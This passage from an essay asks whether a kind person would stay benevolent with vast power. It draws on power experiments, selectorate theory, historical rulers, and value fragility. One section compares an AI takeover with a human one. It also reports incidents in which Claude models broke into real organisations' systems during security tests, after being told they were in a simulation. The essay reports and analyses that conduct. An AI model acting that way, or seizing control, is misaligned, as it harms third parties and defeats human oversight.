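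The effect seemed to depend on whether others could see the help. Power increased visible helping by 0.75 standard deviations, a large effect, and appeared to reduce unseen helping by 0.37, although that estimate was also compatible with no effect. Power also increased helping when an appeal stressed the benefits to the helper, but not when it stressed other people's needs. Taken at face value, these results suggest that powerful people care more than other people do about looking generous, but no more about the people they help.

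The figures are too unreliable to support strong conclusions, however. Two experiments appear to be counted twice in the visible group, once as unpublished work and once as published work. In the data that Zhu and colleagues list, 5 of the 13 results for unseen help are negative even though their margins of error lie almost entirely above zero. If the minus signs are mistakes, correcting them raises the simple average of the 13 results from about −0.4 to 0.14, and the apparent harm disappears. The visible results are more consistent, since all ten are positive.

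### Are rich people more selfish?

Wealth gives people some independence from others, so researchers have also asked whether it makes them less kind. In 2012 Paul Piff and colleagues reported seven studies in which upper-class people behaved less ethically. In one, drivers of expensive cars in the San Francisco Bay Area were more likely to cut off pedestrians at a crossing. In another, people led to feel high-ranking took more sweets from a jar meant for children.

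Larger samples have mostly shown the opposite. In big representative surveys from several countries, higher-class people were more likely to give to charity and gave a larger share of their income. James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop tested behaviour directly in a field experiment published in 2021. They deliberately misdelivered letters to expensive and cheap homes, whose occupants didn't know they were in an experiment. The richer households were substantially more likely to send the letters on.

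*Social class and prosociality* (2025), led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Psychology, combined 471 studies from both sides, covering 2.34 million people (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2025). Higher-class people were slightly more generous and cooperative (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025, *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*).

The dispute is a reason to be wary of any single striking experiment on power, including the leader games. It is also slightly relevant to Maria. Some psychologists had expected poorer people to be kinder because they rely on mutual help, which implies that people who no longer need their neighbours should become more selfish. On average they don't seem to, although this may be partly because rich people can better afford to be kind. Rich people also still have to worry about the police, the tax office and what their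 friends think, so these studies show what happens when people become less dependent on others but remain accountable to them.

### From a few francs to vast power

Nobody in these experiments had much power. The Swiss leaders earned about $12 to $98, and the first of the two games took around 15 minutes. The researchers wrote the list of options, recorded every choice and could have stopped the session at any time. No leader could change the rules, promote her friends or prevent anyone from publishing what she had done.

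In some ways the games probably make people look worse than they are. A selfish option on an official answer sheet seems permitted, and the loss to others is trivial. In the version paid in euros, the ordinary selfish choice cost a lone follower €3. A student who takes €3 from a classmate may be horrified at the thought of taking her house. Most participants were business students aged about 21, who may not be typical, and none had time to develop a sense of responsibility for their followers.

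Other features of the experiment could make people look better than they would be as rulers. The high-power leaders became more selfish at each stage, and the experiment ended before it was clear whether that would level off. They had no flatterers or enemies, and they did not have years to persuade themselves that they deserved more than other people. They were also still students, whom others could hold to account outside the laboratory.

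Which error is larger probably depends on the standard of benevolence. The games are likely to underestimate Maria's willingness to refrain from killing or enslaving people, because someone can be greedy over small sums and still find murder unthinkable. But they may well overestimate her willingness to give her power back, since no leader in the games had to decide whether to give up the position, and Maria would have far more to lose by resigning than any of those leaders.

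There is no sensible way to extrapolate the percentages to power over eight billion people. The games compare leaders who have one follower with leaders who have three, and one of the two experiments that varied the number of followers separately found no effect on what leaders took. The experiments do give good reason to doubt that someone's conduct will stay the same just because she sincerely endorses a fair standard beforehand. But they leave out the character of people who seek power, which matters for most rulers because few are chosen at random. Bendahan and colleagues appointed their leaders at random to separate the effects of power from that character.

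## Rulers, animals and the question of who gains power

Maria never asked for power and can't lose it, whereas most rulers wanted it, fought for it and then had to work to keep it. So we need some idea of why so many rulers behaved badly before we treat their history as evidence about her.

There are at least four possible explanations. Power may change people for the worse. It may reveal what they were like all along, by removing whatever held them back. The job may attract people who were already worse than average. Or staying in power may require cruelty, whoever is in charge. All four could be true at once, but they lead to different expectations about someone who doesn't need supporters to hold power.

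| Why rulers behave badly | What to expect of Maria |
|---|---|
| Power changes them | She gets worse, however kind she was before |
| Power reveals them | She acts on the values she already had, good or bad |
| Power attracts bad candidates | She does better than most rulers, because she never sought the job |
| Keeping power requires cruelty | She has no need to be cruel, and no need to please anyone either |

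Only the first gives a reason to distrust everybody. The laboratory studies of power suggest some mixture of the first two but can't test the others.

### A disposition that waits for power

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the dangers of advanced AI, gave an evolutionary reason to think that power changes people. Suppose that the leader of an ancestral tribe could leave more descendants by taking several wives and giving his own children more of the meat. A man who announced this plan would not become leader, and he might fail to hide it because people are imperfect liars. Natural selection could therefore have produced young men who sincerely believe that the present leaders are corrupt and that the tribe would be better off under someone new. Once such a man leads the tribe, he finds that he enjoys power and feels that he deserves a reward for his trouble.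 He never lied to anyone, because the dispositions behind his later conduct were inactive until he had power.

*Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, an essay Yudkowsky wrote in the same year, puts the idea more generally. People act for a sincere, unselfish reason, but as they do, other evolved tendencies lead them to turn the results to their own advantage.

If this is right, even a perfect lie detector would not help anyone choose a ruler. Maria's record as a neighbour would not help much either, because a disposition triggered by power would not have shown while she had none.

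The evidence for the theory is thin, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that readers might call it a just-so story. Hunter-gatherer bands tend to be fairly egalitarian, and their members join forces against a man who tries to dominate them, so our ancestors may have had few chiefs for selection to favour. The theory also fits some of the worst rulers badly. Stalin lived plainly for a man who could have had almost anything, and he reportedly refused to exchange a captured German field marshal for his own son. He used his power to get more of it and to destroy supposed enemies. Not every tyrant had good intentions to lose, either. A revolutionary who believed from the start that communism was worth killing for could later kill people without having changed.

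Yudkowsky thought the temptation could be resisted. After a journalist wrote a hostile article about him, he began writing his own account and realised that he was free to tell only his side of the story, with nobody to correct him. This gave him a rush of pleasure, which he took a few minutes to fight down. He concluded that people who have resisted such a temptation should look for ways to avoid unchecked power, rather than decide that they can safely hold it.

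An emulation of Maria would inherit any disposition she had to be corrupted by power, but a machine designed from scratch need not have it. According to *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, a well-designed AI would not be open to such corruption.

### The price of staying in power

Selectorate theory explains bad government without appealing to rulers' character. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that leaders want to stay in office. To do so, a leader must keep the loyalty of a *winning coalition*, a group drawn from the *selectorate*, which is everyone who has some say in who leads. In a democracy the coalition may contain millions of voters, while in a dictatorship it may be a few hundred officers and officials.

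Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend on staying in power. If she needs 1,000 supporters, she can give each of them $1 million. If she needs 10 million, she can give each only $100, so she would do better to build roads and hospitals that all of them can use. The theory therefore predicts that rulers with small coalitions will enrich their supporters and neglect everybody else. Supporters stay loyal if the coalition is small and the selectorate is large, because the ruler can easily replace them and they might get nothing under her successor.

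Bueno de Mesquita has illustrated this with Leopold II, who ruled two countries at once. In Belgium he had to work with a parliament, and during his reign the country restricted child labour and gave all adult men the vote. In the Congo Free State, his private possession from 1885 to 1908, he answered to hardly anyone. His agents used hostage-taking, flogging and killing to force people to gather rubber. Historians disagree about the number of deaths, but many put it in the millions.

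The same man ruled both countries, so his character alone cannot explain the difference. But he was also far more distant from the people of the Congo. He never went there, and like many Europeans of his time he regarded Africans as inferior. The contrast may therefore come as much from social distance as from his need for support.

Fear of rivals is another reason for cruelty that Maria would not have. When Mehmed III became Ottoman sultan in 1595, he had his 19 brothers strangled. The empire had no fixed rule about which prince should inherit, and any brother left alive might have raised an army. During the following century, sultans usually confined their brothers to the palace instead of killing them.

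Selectorate theory makes no clear prediction about a ruler who needs no coalition. Maria could spend everything as she liked, so what she did would depend on what she wanted. But the theory does suggest giving less weight to both the cruelty of dictators and the schools and hospitals that elected leaders built as evidence of what those rulers wanted, because they did some of each to stay in office.

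### Who wants the job

Brian Klaas, a political scientist, argues in *Corruptible* that corrupt people are more likely to seek power. *Why do corrupt people end up in power?* (2022), an introduction to an interview with him, presents this as one part of the problem and the effect of power on those who get it as the other.

Experiments on career choice support Klaas up to a point. In 2017 Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang reported on students in Bangalore who rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Those whose reports were suspiciously high were more likely to want government jobs. In 2019 Sebastian Barfort and colleagues found the opposite in Denmark, where the more honest students were keener on public service. Denmark has much less official corruption than India, which probably makes its civil service less appealing to people hoping for bribes. So power does not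 always attract bad candidates, but unchecked power may especially attract them, since they have the most to gain from the lack of checks.

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann write about a much rarer kind of person, whom they call "malevolent". Such people have high levels of narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). Althaus and Baumann argue that dictators with these traits were involved in some of the worst catastrophes in history, and that technologies such as advanced AI could let such people do lasting damage to humanity's future. They suggest developing tests of malevolence that candidates can't cheat, which could then be used to screen heads of government and chief executives.

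It is hard to say how much of history this explains, because biographers often infer a dictator's personality from what he did in office, and using that personality to explain his actions would be circular. A good test would still be useful, but mainly for removing the worst candidates. People with ordinary greed or self-righteousness would pass, and the Swiss leaders who scored well for honesty still took more as their power grew.

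If bad candidates were the only problem, Maria would make a fairly safe ruler. But vast power isn't assigned at random. Anyone who gained it would most likely have tried to get it, perhaps by force, so the average person's kindness is little evidence of how such a ruler would behave.

### Rulers who held back

George Washington gave up power twice. He resigned as commander of the army in 1783, after winning the American War of Independence, and left the presidency in 1797 after two terms. Danny Hillis, a computer designer who has compared the first leaders of new countries, writes that the first resignation reportedly astounded King George III and set a pattern for later American leaders.

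It is less clear how much Washington gave up. His soldiers were owed months of pay, the states were protective of their independence, and he had no children of his own to inherit a throne. If he had tried to become king, he might have failed or gained little he wanted. He also kept the most absolute power he had, which was over enslaved people. When he died in 1799, more than 300 enslaved people lived at Mount Vernon. He owned over 120 of them, and his will freed them only after his wife's death. When Ona Judge, a young woman enslaved in his household, escaped in 1796, he repeatedly tried to get her back.

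Giving up power doesn't prove that a ruler is merciful. The Roman general Sulla took Rome by force, became dictator with no fixed term in 82 BC, and had his enemies killed by publishing lists of their names and offering rewards to anyone who killed them. He then rewrote the constitution, resigned and retired to the country.

Steven Byrnes sets out both sides of the argument over whether power must corrupt, and cites Lee Kuan Yew as a hopeful example. Lee was prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990, and in Byrnes's view he had great but not absolute power and stayed fairly sane and humble. Average income in those years rose from under $500 to about $12,000. Lee let investigators pursue one of his own ministers for corruption, and he wanted his family to demolish his house after his death instead of preserving it. But his government locked up opponents without trial. One of them, Chia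 Thye Poh, spent 23 years in detention and several more under restrictions. Hillis also points out that Lee, unlike Washington, held on to power for decades.

Voters and foreign investors could also make things difficult for Lee. In 1984 he worried that well-educated women were having too few children. His government gave the children of graduate mothers priority in choosing schools, and offered some poorer, less educated mothers cash to be sterilised. His party's share of the vote fell from about 78% in 1980 to about 65% in that year's election, and the government soon dropped the school scheme. Lee seems to have sincerely believed he was acting for Singapore's good. Maria could have an equally bad idea with equally good intentions, and no election would show her how many people hated it.

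Extending this list would not settle the question. Stalin fits all four explanations: he sought power, rose through a violent party, had rivals to fear and may have been cruel from the start. Nobody measured his kindness before and after he took over. We also can't count the people who would have ruled well but never wanted to. Selective examples can make either answer look right. Even Stalin fell short of vast power, since he depended on guards, generals and doctors.

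In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with how the country is doing. Economic growth tended to change noticeably after an autocrat died, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse, but not after a democratic leader died. Growth is a poor measure of benevolence, but the result suggests that a ruler's personal qualities matter more when fewer people can check her.

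### Farmed animals

Humans already have something close to vast power over other animals. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, according to the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization. That is about ten for every person alive. Alison Mood and colleagues estimated in 2023 that fish farms kill between 78 billion and 171 billion fish a year. The Sentience Institute, which studies how people's concern for other beings changes, estimates that 99% of farmed animals in the United States live in factory farms, where many have little room to move.

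Most people who pay for farm animals to be mistreated are good to their neighbours. The mistreatment can't be explained by bad people seeking power, because nearly everyone takes part and hardly anyone sought power over animals. Nor do people need to mistreat animals to keep that power. The remaining explanations are that power has changed people or that it has revealed how little they care about animals, and the second is simpler.

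Someone can believe that it is fine to kill a chicken and unthinkable to kill a child, so her treatment of chickens need not carry over to her treatment of human subjects. But people have often left other humans out of their *moral circle*, the set of beings whose interests they take into account. Washington, for example, drew a line between citizens and slaves. A ruler who could make laws for everyone would also decide whose interests count, and those she left out would have no way to object.

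A more hopeful reply is that much of what happens on farms conflicts with people's stated values. In a 2017 Sentience Institute survey, 49% of American adults supported a ban on factory farming and 47% supported a ban on slaughterhouses. Researchers at Oklahoma State University found similar support for the slaughterhouse ban when they repeated the question. Yet only a few per cent of Americans are vegetarian.

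Votes on farm animal welfare have had mixed results. In 2018 about 63% of Californian voters backed a law against selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces. In 2022 about 63% of Swiss voters rejected a plan to phase out factory farming.

If the survey answers are sincere, people may be failing to act on their values because doing so is inconvenient and one shopper makes almost no difference. Neither reason would apply to Maria, who could close every factory farm with one order and, with enough technology, give everyone meat that never came from an animal. Vast power might then make her kinder to animals than she was as a caretaker. A less flattering explanation is that people can express disapproval in a survey without giving anything up, and that they prefer not to know how their food is made, much as many dictators in the laboratory preferred not to click the button.

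Dog owners decide what their dogs eat, where they sleep, whether they breed and often when they die, and most owners love their dogs and look after them well. A ruler who felt the same way about humanity would keep people alive and comfortable, but she might have them sterilized and would not leave them free to run their own lives.

### Whether a human ruler would be worse than an AI

Some people fear that an AI system will seize control of the world, and others that a person will use AI to do so. In a research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson compares the two and leans, without much confidence, towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse. Much of his argument is about what sort of person would take over.

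Davidson argues that the average person falls well short of their own moral standards, partly because selfishness often paid off in evolution and often still does in ordinary life. He argues that current AI models are kinder, more patient and more honest than people because developers reward them for being so and can watch them much more closely than anyone can watch a growing child. He worries that this advantage will weaken as more of their training rewards success at tasks such as writing software.

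Events in 2026 have made that first premise harder to accept as it stands. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models, wrongly told that they were in a simulation without internet access, broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes such incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. These faults would be dangerous even in a ruler without malice.

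Averages matter less than they seem to, however, because an average person or AI system would not take over the world. Davidson therefore asks what the ones that did would be like, which also depends on how much values vary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people's values average 0 on a scale of goodness with a standard deviation of 1, and that AI systems' values average 1 with a standard deviation of 2. The AI systems are better on average, but we are much less sure what any of them is like. If only those scoring below −1 would seize power, that is about 16% of each group. The people in that 16% average about −1.5 and the AI systems about −2, so the AI systems that would seize power are worse than the people who would.

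But Davidson adds that whether someone seizes power may depend less on how good their aims are than on whether they respect laws, property and other people's freedom. An AI system might lack that respect and still aim for a good future for everyone. An AI takeover would then be strong evidence that the developers had failed to make the system cooperative, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good aims.

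The same could be true of an idealistic human revolutionary, but Davidson expects the person who ended up in control to be self-obsessed, and probably high in the traits that Althaus and Baumann describe. A human ruler could be very bad, since some people enjoy cruelty or want revenge, while an AI system with strange goals would have no particular wish to make anyone suffer. He also expects a human ruler to make more catastrophic blunders, unless she took advice from AI.

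He gives one reason for hope. A selfish ruler with complete security and almost unlimited wealth would gain little from mistreating anyone, and so might behave better after taking over than she did while gaining power. This agrees with selectorate theory, but it doesn't rule out mistreatment driven by sadism or revenge. It also assumes that her wants can be satisfied, and they can't be if she wants every star in the galaxy or wants other people to be beneath her.

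Commenters on LessWrong objected to several parts of the Forethought note. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, thought the argument was correct if AI systems are easy to align with human values and wrong if they are hard to align. He expected developers to rely more on training that rewards results, which would make alignment harder. Others disputed the claim that AI models are nice, saying that they only act nice. A defender of the models asked what the difference was if a model never drops the act. The obvious answer is the King Lear problem. No model has yet controlled the world, so we haven't seen whether one would keep up the act if it did.

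The longest exchange was about extinction. One commenter argued that an AI takeover would be much more likely than a human one to wipe out humanity, because almost no competent person wants that. The commenter reasoned that once people have food and shelter, most of what they want involves other people, whether it is love or having everyone cower in fear, so a dictator would need some people alive.

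Another commenter replied that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them to cooperate. Hitler protected his inner circle while murdering millions, and he might have killed nearly everyone if machines could have done all the work. If AI companions were funnier, friendlier and more attractive than people, a dictator might not need humans for company either. The first commenter doubted that most people would accept such substitutes, and added that even a terrible regime leaves survivors who might change it.

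That reply relies on a very low standard. If a ruler keeps people alive because she wants an audience, their survival depends on her continuing to want one, and she decides what the audience has to do.

Someone else suggested that distance might protect people from a human dictator. Few power-hungry people care what happens in other galaxies, so if people spread across space, most of the future could go fairly well, with the worst conditions in places the dictator could see. Others pointed out that many people have strong and sometimes ugly opinions about how everyone ought to live. A dictator with such opinions probably wouldn't leave distant people alone, though one who only wanted to be rich and admired might.

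### Trusting people by name

Yudkowsky has written some of the bleakest arguments about power, but he has also said he would trust Paul Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman with a great deal of it. In a 2018 critique of Christiano's plan for safe AI, published by MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, he considers machines that imitate a human exactly and so would be as trustworthy as the person they copied. If that person were Christiano or Shulman, he was "pretty much okay" with somebody giving them the keys to the universe, expecting that they would later give the keys back.

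Choosing someone by name avoids part of the selection problem, since neither man was trying to take over the world. The people choosing may also have years of evidence about how a candidate reasons, admits mistakes and treats people who can do nothing for him, which is much better evidence than a lift to the hospital. If power mostly reveals character or attracts bad candidates, choosing carefully could make a large difference.

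According to Byrnes, some people he has shown the remark to find it obviously true, while others think Yudkowsky is not cynical enough about absolute power. The sceptics can use Yudkowsky's own evolutionary argument, because if power brings out dispositions that a person didn't know he had, his friends can't have seen them either.

The condition that he would return the keys makes the proposal much easier to accept. He would only have to avoid doing anything terrible until then, rather than rule well for ever or work out what a very good future would be. But nobody could make him return them. He would have to decide when the emergency was over, who should receive the keys and whether they could be trusted, and a conscientious person might keep finding reasons to wait a little longer.

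In 2008, Yudkowsky set a stricter standard in a reply to readers of his evolutionary argument. He wrote that if somebody tells a few stories about refusing power, people should praise each refusal but not trust that person to be a good tyrant.

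## Why the same good conduct can come from values that diverge at scale

Suppose Maria's kindness expresses values she really holds, and power does not change them. The fourth premise is that acting on those values at enormous scale would be good for other people. This could still be false, because her conduct so far doesn't show what those values would lead her to do with far more power than she has ever had.

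### Three people who each give ten

Ana, Ben and Clara each divide what they have between themselves and other people. Let x be the amount a person keeps and y the amount they give away. Each of them tries to make one quantity as large as possible:

- Ana: 90 ln(x) + y
- Ben: x + 10 ln(y)
- Clara: 90 ln(x) + 10 ln(y)

The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so each extra unit of the quantity inside it adds less than the one before. If x is the amount kept and y the amount given away, an extra unit is worth 90/x to Ana if she keeps it and 1 if she gives it away. She keeps 90 units, where the two values are equal, and gives away the rest. An extra unit is worth 1 to Ben if he keeps it and 10/y if he gives it away, so he gives away 10 units and keeps the rest. For Clara, an extra unit is worth 90/x if she keeps it and 10/y if she gives it away, so she always gives away a tenth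 of what she has.

| Units available | Ana gives | Ben gives | Clara gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 110 | 20 | 10 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 999,910 | 10 | 100,000 |

The three people look equally generous when each has 100 units. With a million units, Ana gives nearly everything away and Ben still gives 10. Power has not changed what Ben wants. When each has only 50 units, he even looks like the kindest of the three, so someone who ranked them by their generosity then would get the order for a million units backwards.

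Maria could be like any of them. If she is like Ben, life under her could be hard even though she doesn't want to hurt anyone, because a ruler of the world controls everyone's resources, and other people have to do without whatever she keeps.

In this example, a small pay rise would reveal the difference, since Ana would give away all of it and Ben none. Real windfalls are informative for the same reason. The people who received $10,000 from wealthy donors spent most of it in ways that benefited others, which makes them look more like Ana than Ben. But we can always imagine two people who behave alike up to the largest sum anyone has tested and differently beyond it. Some things also can't be bought today, such as another thousand years of life, so people's spending doesn't show how much they would take from others to get them.

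### Agreement on ordinary cases

Even Ana would have to decide how to use her 999,910 units for other people. Maria has rarely had to think about what makes a life go well, because a neighbour who needs to get to hospital needs a lift whatever the answer is.

Scott Alexander's *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life* (2018) argues that moral theories agree about ordinary cases because people fitted all of them to the same ordinary judgements. A utilitarian, a religious believer and someone who thinks morality is a set of rules all think that stealing from the poor is wrong, but they want very different things at the extremes. In Alexander's caricatures, the utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, fills the universe with rats on heroin, the believer has everybody sing God's praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and the follower of rules ends up a libertarian.

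He compares this to the railway in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland a passenger can take any line, because they all go the same way. After that the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Maria has spent her life on the shared stretch of track. Her neighbours can't tell which line she is on, and she may not know either.

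### Values outside familiar territory

A moral theory at least gives a definite answer in an extreme case, but Wei Dai, a programmer and cryptographer who writes about AI safety, suggested in 2018 that a person's values might not. Dai compared them to programs that label photographs. These can fail after a distribution shift, when new pictures differ from the ones they were trained on, or on *adversarial examples*, pictures altered slightly to fool them. Human values also developed in a narrow range of conditions. Dai argued that if people suddenly gained great power, their moral development might not keep up, and their values might give more or less random answers.

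A commenter asked how this could be a mistake, since a person's values are supposed to be the standard for judging mistakes. Dai replied that those values probably make sense only in a small region of possible situations. Outside that region, there is little reason to treat whatever a person chooses as what she really wants.

New technology could also produce temptations much stronger than today's video games, and moral arguments that are wrong but extremely convincing. Dai thought attackers would have the advantage. Someone trying to manipulate Maria can easily check whether she has been persuaded, while she may find it hard to tell manipulation from good advice. A fanatic can protect himself by refusing to listen, but a conscientious ruler who did the same would give up on learning things she knows she still has to learn.

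Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the comparison with image classifiers was weaker than it seemed, because people can reason explicitly and notice when they are out of their depth. He added that their reasoning has worked well in conditions very unlike those they evolved in, while a classifier can fail on a picture almost identical to ones it has seen. Dai answered that Nazism and cults had overcome these defences with only human persuasion. Shah agreed that explicit reasoning probably has such weaknesses, but thought the case for them was less clear.

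Much of the best evidence for Shah's view comes from science and engineering, where a bad idea tends to fail visibly. A bridge built on a false theory falls down, but nothing comparable happens to a ruler who acts on a false theory of what people are owed. Some moral reasoning has generalized well, such as the arguments against slavery, though most people took a very long time to accept them.

Paul Christiano also replied to Dai, agreeing that people behave badly in some situations and that deliberating well is hard. He said they disagreed mildly about how important the problem is compared with others and how much anyone can do about it.

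Another commenter, Vladimir Slepnev, thought that reflection itself was the danger. If a grand theory implies that someone should kill a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, and she feels instinctively that this is wrong, she should clearly trust her instinct. Dai replied with a case in which instinct offers little help. Someone playing a game on a very powerful computer discovers that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. May she switch the computer off? Does it matter if she saves the game first but never intends to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in other copies? Leaving it on could also be wrong, because she might be wasting a machine that could do far more good. Dai later suggested using instinct and reasoning to check each other, which seems sensible, but a ruler would still not know what to do when they conflict or when neither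 provides an answer.

### Value fragility

Yudkowsky has argued for value fragility, the thesis that optimising very hard for slightly wrong values produces a nearly worthless result. Optimising here means searching for whatever scores highest by some standard and bringing it about.

Each of his examples leaves out one thing people care about. If boredom didn't matter, the best future might be a single wonderful experience repeated forever. If contact with reality didn't matter, it might be a world of people living in machines that feed them pleasant illusions. If consciousness didn't matter, it might contain busy, successful beings who feel nothing.

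The AI researcher Katja Grace has replied that the same method could show that faces are fragile, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet programs that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. Real errors may be smaller and more evenly spread than the ones Yudkowsky imagines. For example, a person who grew up among other people is unlikely to have missed the whole idea of boredom.

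A more general argument for fragility starts from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), describes a version called *extremal Goodhart*. Two standards may be closely correlated among the options people ordinarily consider. Extreme optimisation searches a much larger set of options, and if the two standards are unrelated there, the option that scores highest by one is no better than a random option by the other.

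Suppose a ruler rates a million familiar policies by her own slightly wrong standard, and her ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with how good the policies really are. If both follow a bell curve, her favourite policy should be about 4.9 standard deviations above average by her standard. In reality it should be at about 3.9, while the best policy should be at about 4.9. This gap is what people usually mean by "the tails come apart", and it isn't a disaster, since her favourite is still excellent.

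Now suppose that vast power gives her a trillion strange new options, such as redesigning everybody's mind, and that her ratings of these are unrelated to their real value. Her new favourite will almost certainly be one of them, because the highest of a trillion random scores is about 7.1. But on average it will be no better than a strange option picked at random. Yudkowsky thinks that a random arrangement of matter is worthless. If he is right, her favourite future is most likely worthless too.

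The result depends heavily on how far the correlation falls. If it fell to 0.3 instead of zero, her favourite strange option would have a real value of about 2.1, which is worse than her favourite familiar policy but still better than average. If it stayed above about 0.55, she would do better with the strange options than without them. (These results assume that the real values of the strange and familiar options have the same average and spread.) We therefore need to know when and why the correlation breaks down, and Carlsmith finds that the existing arguments do too little to explain this. He is unimpressed, for example, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a system optimising for some variables will often push the ones it ignores to extreme values. A ruler who maximised harvests and ignored rivers might well ruin the rivers. But that shows the danger of ignoring something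 altogether, and Maria's faults may lie more in caring about things in slightly the wrong proportions.

### Are people "paperclippers" to one another?

In one thought experiment, an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. Writers on AI safety now use "paperclips" for any worthless result of optimising for the wrong thing. Carlsmith asks whether most people are paperclippers relative to each other. The argument from extremal Goodhart, as its supporters usually state it, sets no minimum on how large a difference in values must be to ruin the future, so it should apply to differences between two humans as well as to those between a human and a machine.

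Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss or of pleasant illusions, both of which Yudkowsky considers worthless. Some utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while others care only about preventing suffering. They read the same blogs and think in much the same way, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Even people who agree on bliss could disagree about which kind of pleasure to fill the universe with, an example Carlsmith credits to Carl Shulman. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky suggests, each of these people should regard the others' perfect universe as close to worthless.

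Ordinary selfishness causes the same problem even when people have no philosophical disagreement. Bob and Sally each want good things for themselves, so they can have exactly the same character and still want very different worlds.

Carlsmith takes the argument to its limit. Someone who fully believed it could trust nobody but herself with power, and not even herself next year, because a book or a love affair might have changed her values a little by then. He doesn't hold this view, and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. But anyone who wants to avoid this conclusion has to reject or qualify one of the steps that lead to it, and might then have to apply the same correction to the case of AI.

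Applied to Maria, the argument implies that no test of character could ever be good enough, since nobody's values match anyone else's exactly, and that is a reason to doubt it. Most people would see a large difference between a world under Maria and a world under Stalin, even if neither was the best possible. An argument that puts both in the same category as a world of paperclips probably leaves out something important, at least by any standard of benevolence short of the most ambitious.

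### Would people agree if they thought for longer?

One could defend the fourth premise by claiming that people's values would converge if they reflected carefully. Carlsmith's friends might come to see why contact with reality matters, or Yudkowsky might decide that it matters less than he thought. Humans have similar bodies, genes and brains, and they learn much of their morality from each other, so hoping for convergence isn't unreasonable.

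Carlsmith calls this hope a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He points out that Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares reject the equivalent hope for machines, for reasons that seem to apply to people too. Soares expects the first machine minds to be a tangle of badly fitting parts, whose final goals will depend on how each machine happens to settle its internal conflicts. That is also a fair description of a human mind. Yudkowsky argues that the world corrects false beliefs, because they lead to false predictions, but that nothing corrects a choice of what to value. If so, two people could start with nearly the same mixture of feelings, reason without error, and end up with very different values.

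Philosophers who think there are moral facts for everyone to discover would dispute this, because reflection could then converge on those facts. But even on their view, rulers would have to be willing to reflect and able to do it well.

Writers on AI often picture people as knowing that they are confused about morality and wanting to reason their way to something better. In "Morality is Scary" (2021), Dai suspected that this picture fits moral philosophers and few others. Most people may take their values largely from whatever earns them respect in their group, and they seldom admit this because admitting it wouldn't earn them respect.

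On this account, a person who brings soup to her neighbours in a village that admires generosity might have denounced her teachers in China in 1966, as many students did. More time to think would not necessarily help, since she might use it to become better at whatever her group admired. This is a guess about most people, and Maria may be one of those who would have refused to join in. Her neighbours cannot tell, because in her village the kind thing to do has usually been the respectable thing too.

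### Wants that run out

Davidson's reason for hope about a selfish ruler assumed that her wants could be satisfied. Unless she wants something like having others beneath her, she might have all she wants long before her resources run out, and everything left over could go to other people. Ana, for example, needs only a mild interest in others to become enormously generous once she has her 90 units.

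Carlsmith treats this too as a substantial guess about human psychology. As the three givers show, it depends on which desires run out. Ben's desire to give runs out, but his desire to keep things never does. Plenty of people want to have helped somebody, or to have done their share, and that desire could be satisfied as easily as a desire for comfort. The surveys in which richer people gave away a larger share of their incomes suggest that Ana may be more typical than Ben, although nobody in them was nearly as rich as Maria.

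Clara's case is perhaps the most instructive. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, and a tenth of it would be more than $1,200 per person. That would keep people alive in most places, but it is far less than the average person produces today. If technology made the world a thousand times richer, the same tenth would make everybody wealthy. A modest and steady concern for others is therefore more reassuring in a ruler of a very rich future than in one who takes over tomorrow.

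Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), describes another way values could avoid being fragile. A "nice" ruler cares at least somewhat about how things go by other people's own standards. If Maria had slightly wrong ideas about happiness but also wanted people to get what they wanted, following their wishes would correct some of her mistakes. A good neighbour often takes people's wishes into account in this way when she asks whether they would like help before giving it.

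Carlsmith is cautious about relying on niceness because it may have to be of just the right kind. A ruler who could reshape what people want, for example, could please everyone by making them easy to please. He also says that views that mainly aim to avoid something bad, such as suffering, do not seem fragile. People who held such a view would probably accept each other's ideal worlds. Those who don't hold it may find these worlds unacceptable, because a universe with no one in it contains no suffering.

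### Acts instead of outcomes

So far we have assumed that Maria wants the world to turn out a certain way and does whatever brings that about. Such a desire is a *consequentialist motive*. Much everyday decency works differently. Someone who refuses to lie asks whether what she is about to say is a lie. She isn't trying to reduce the number of lies in the world, and she would not tell one now to avoid telling five later.

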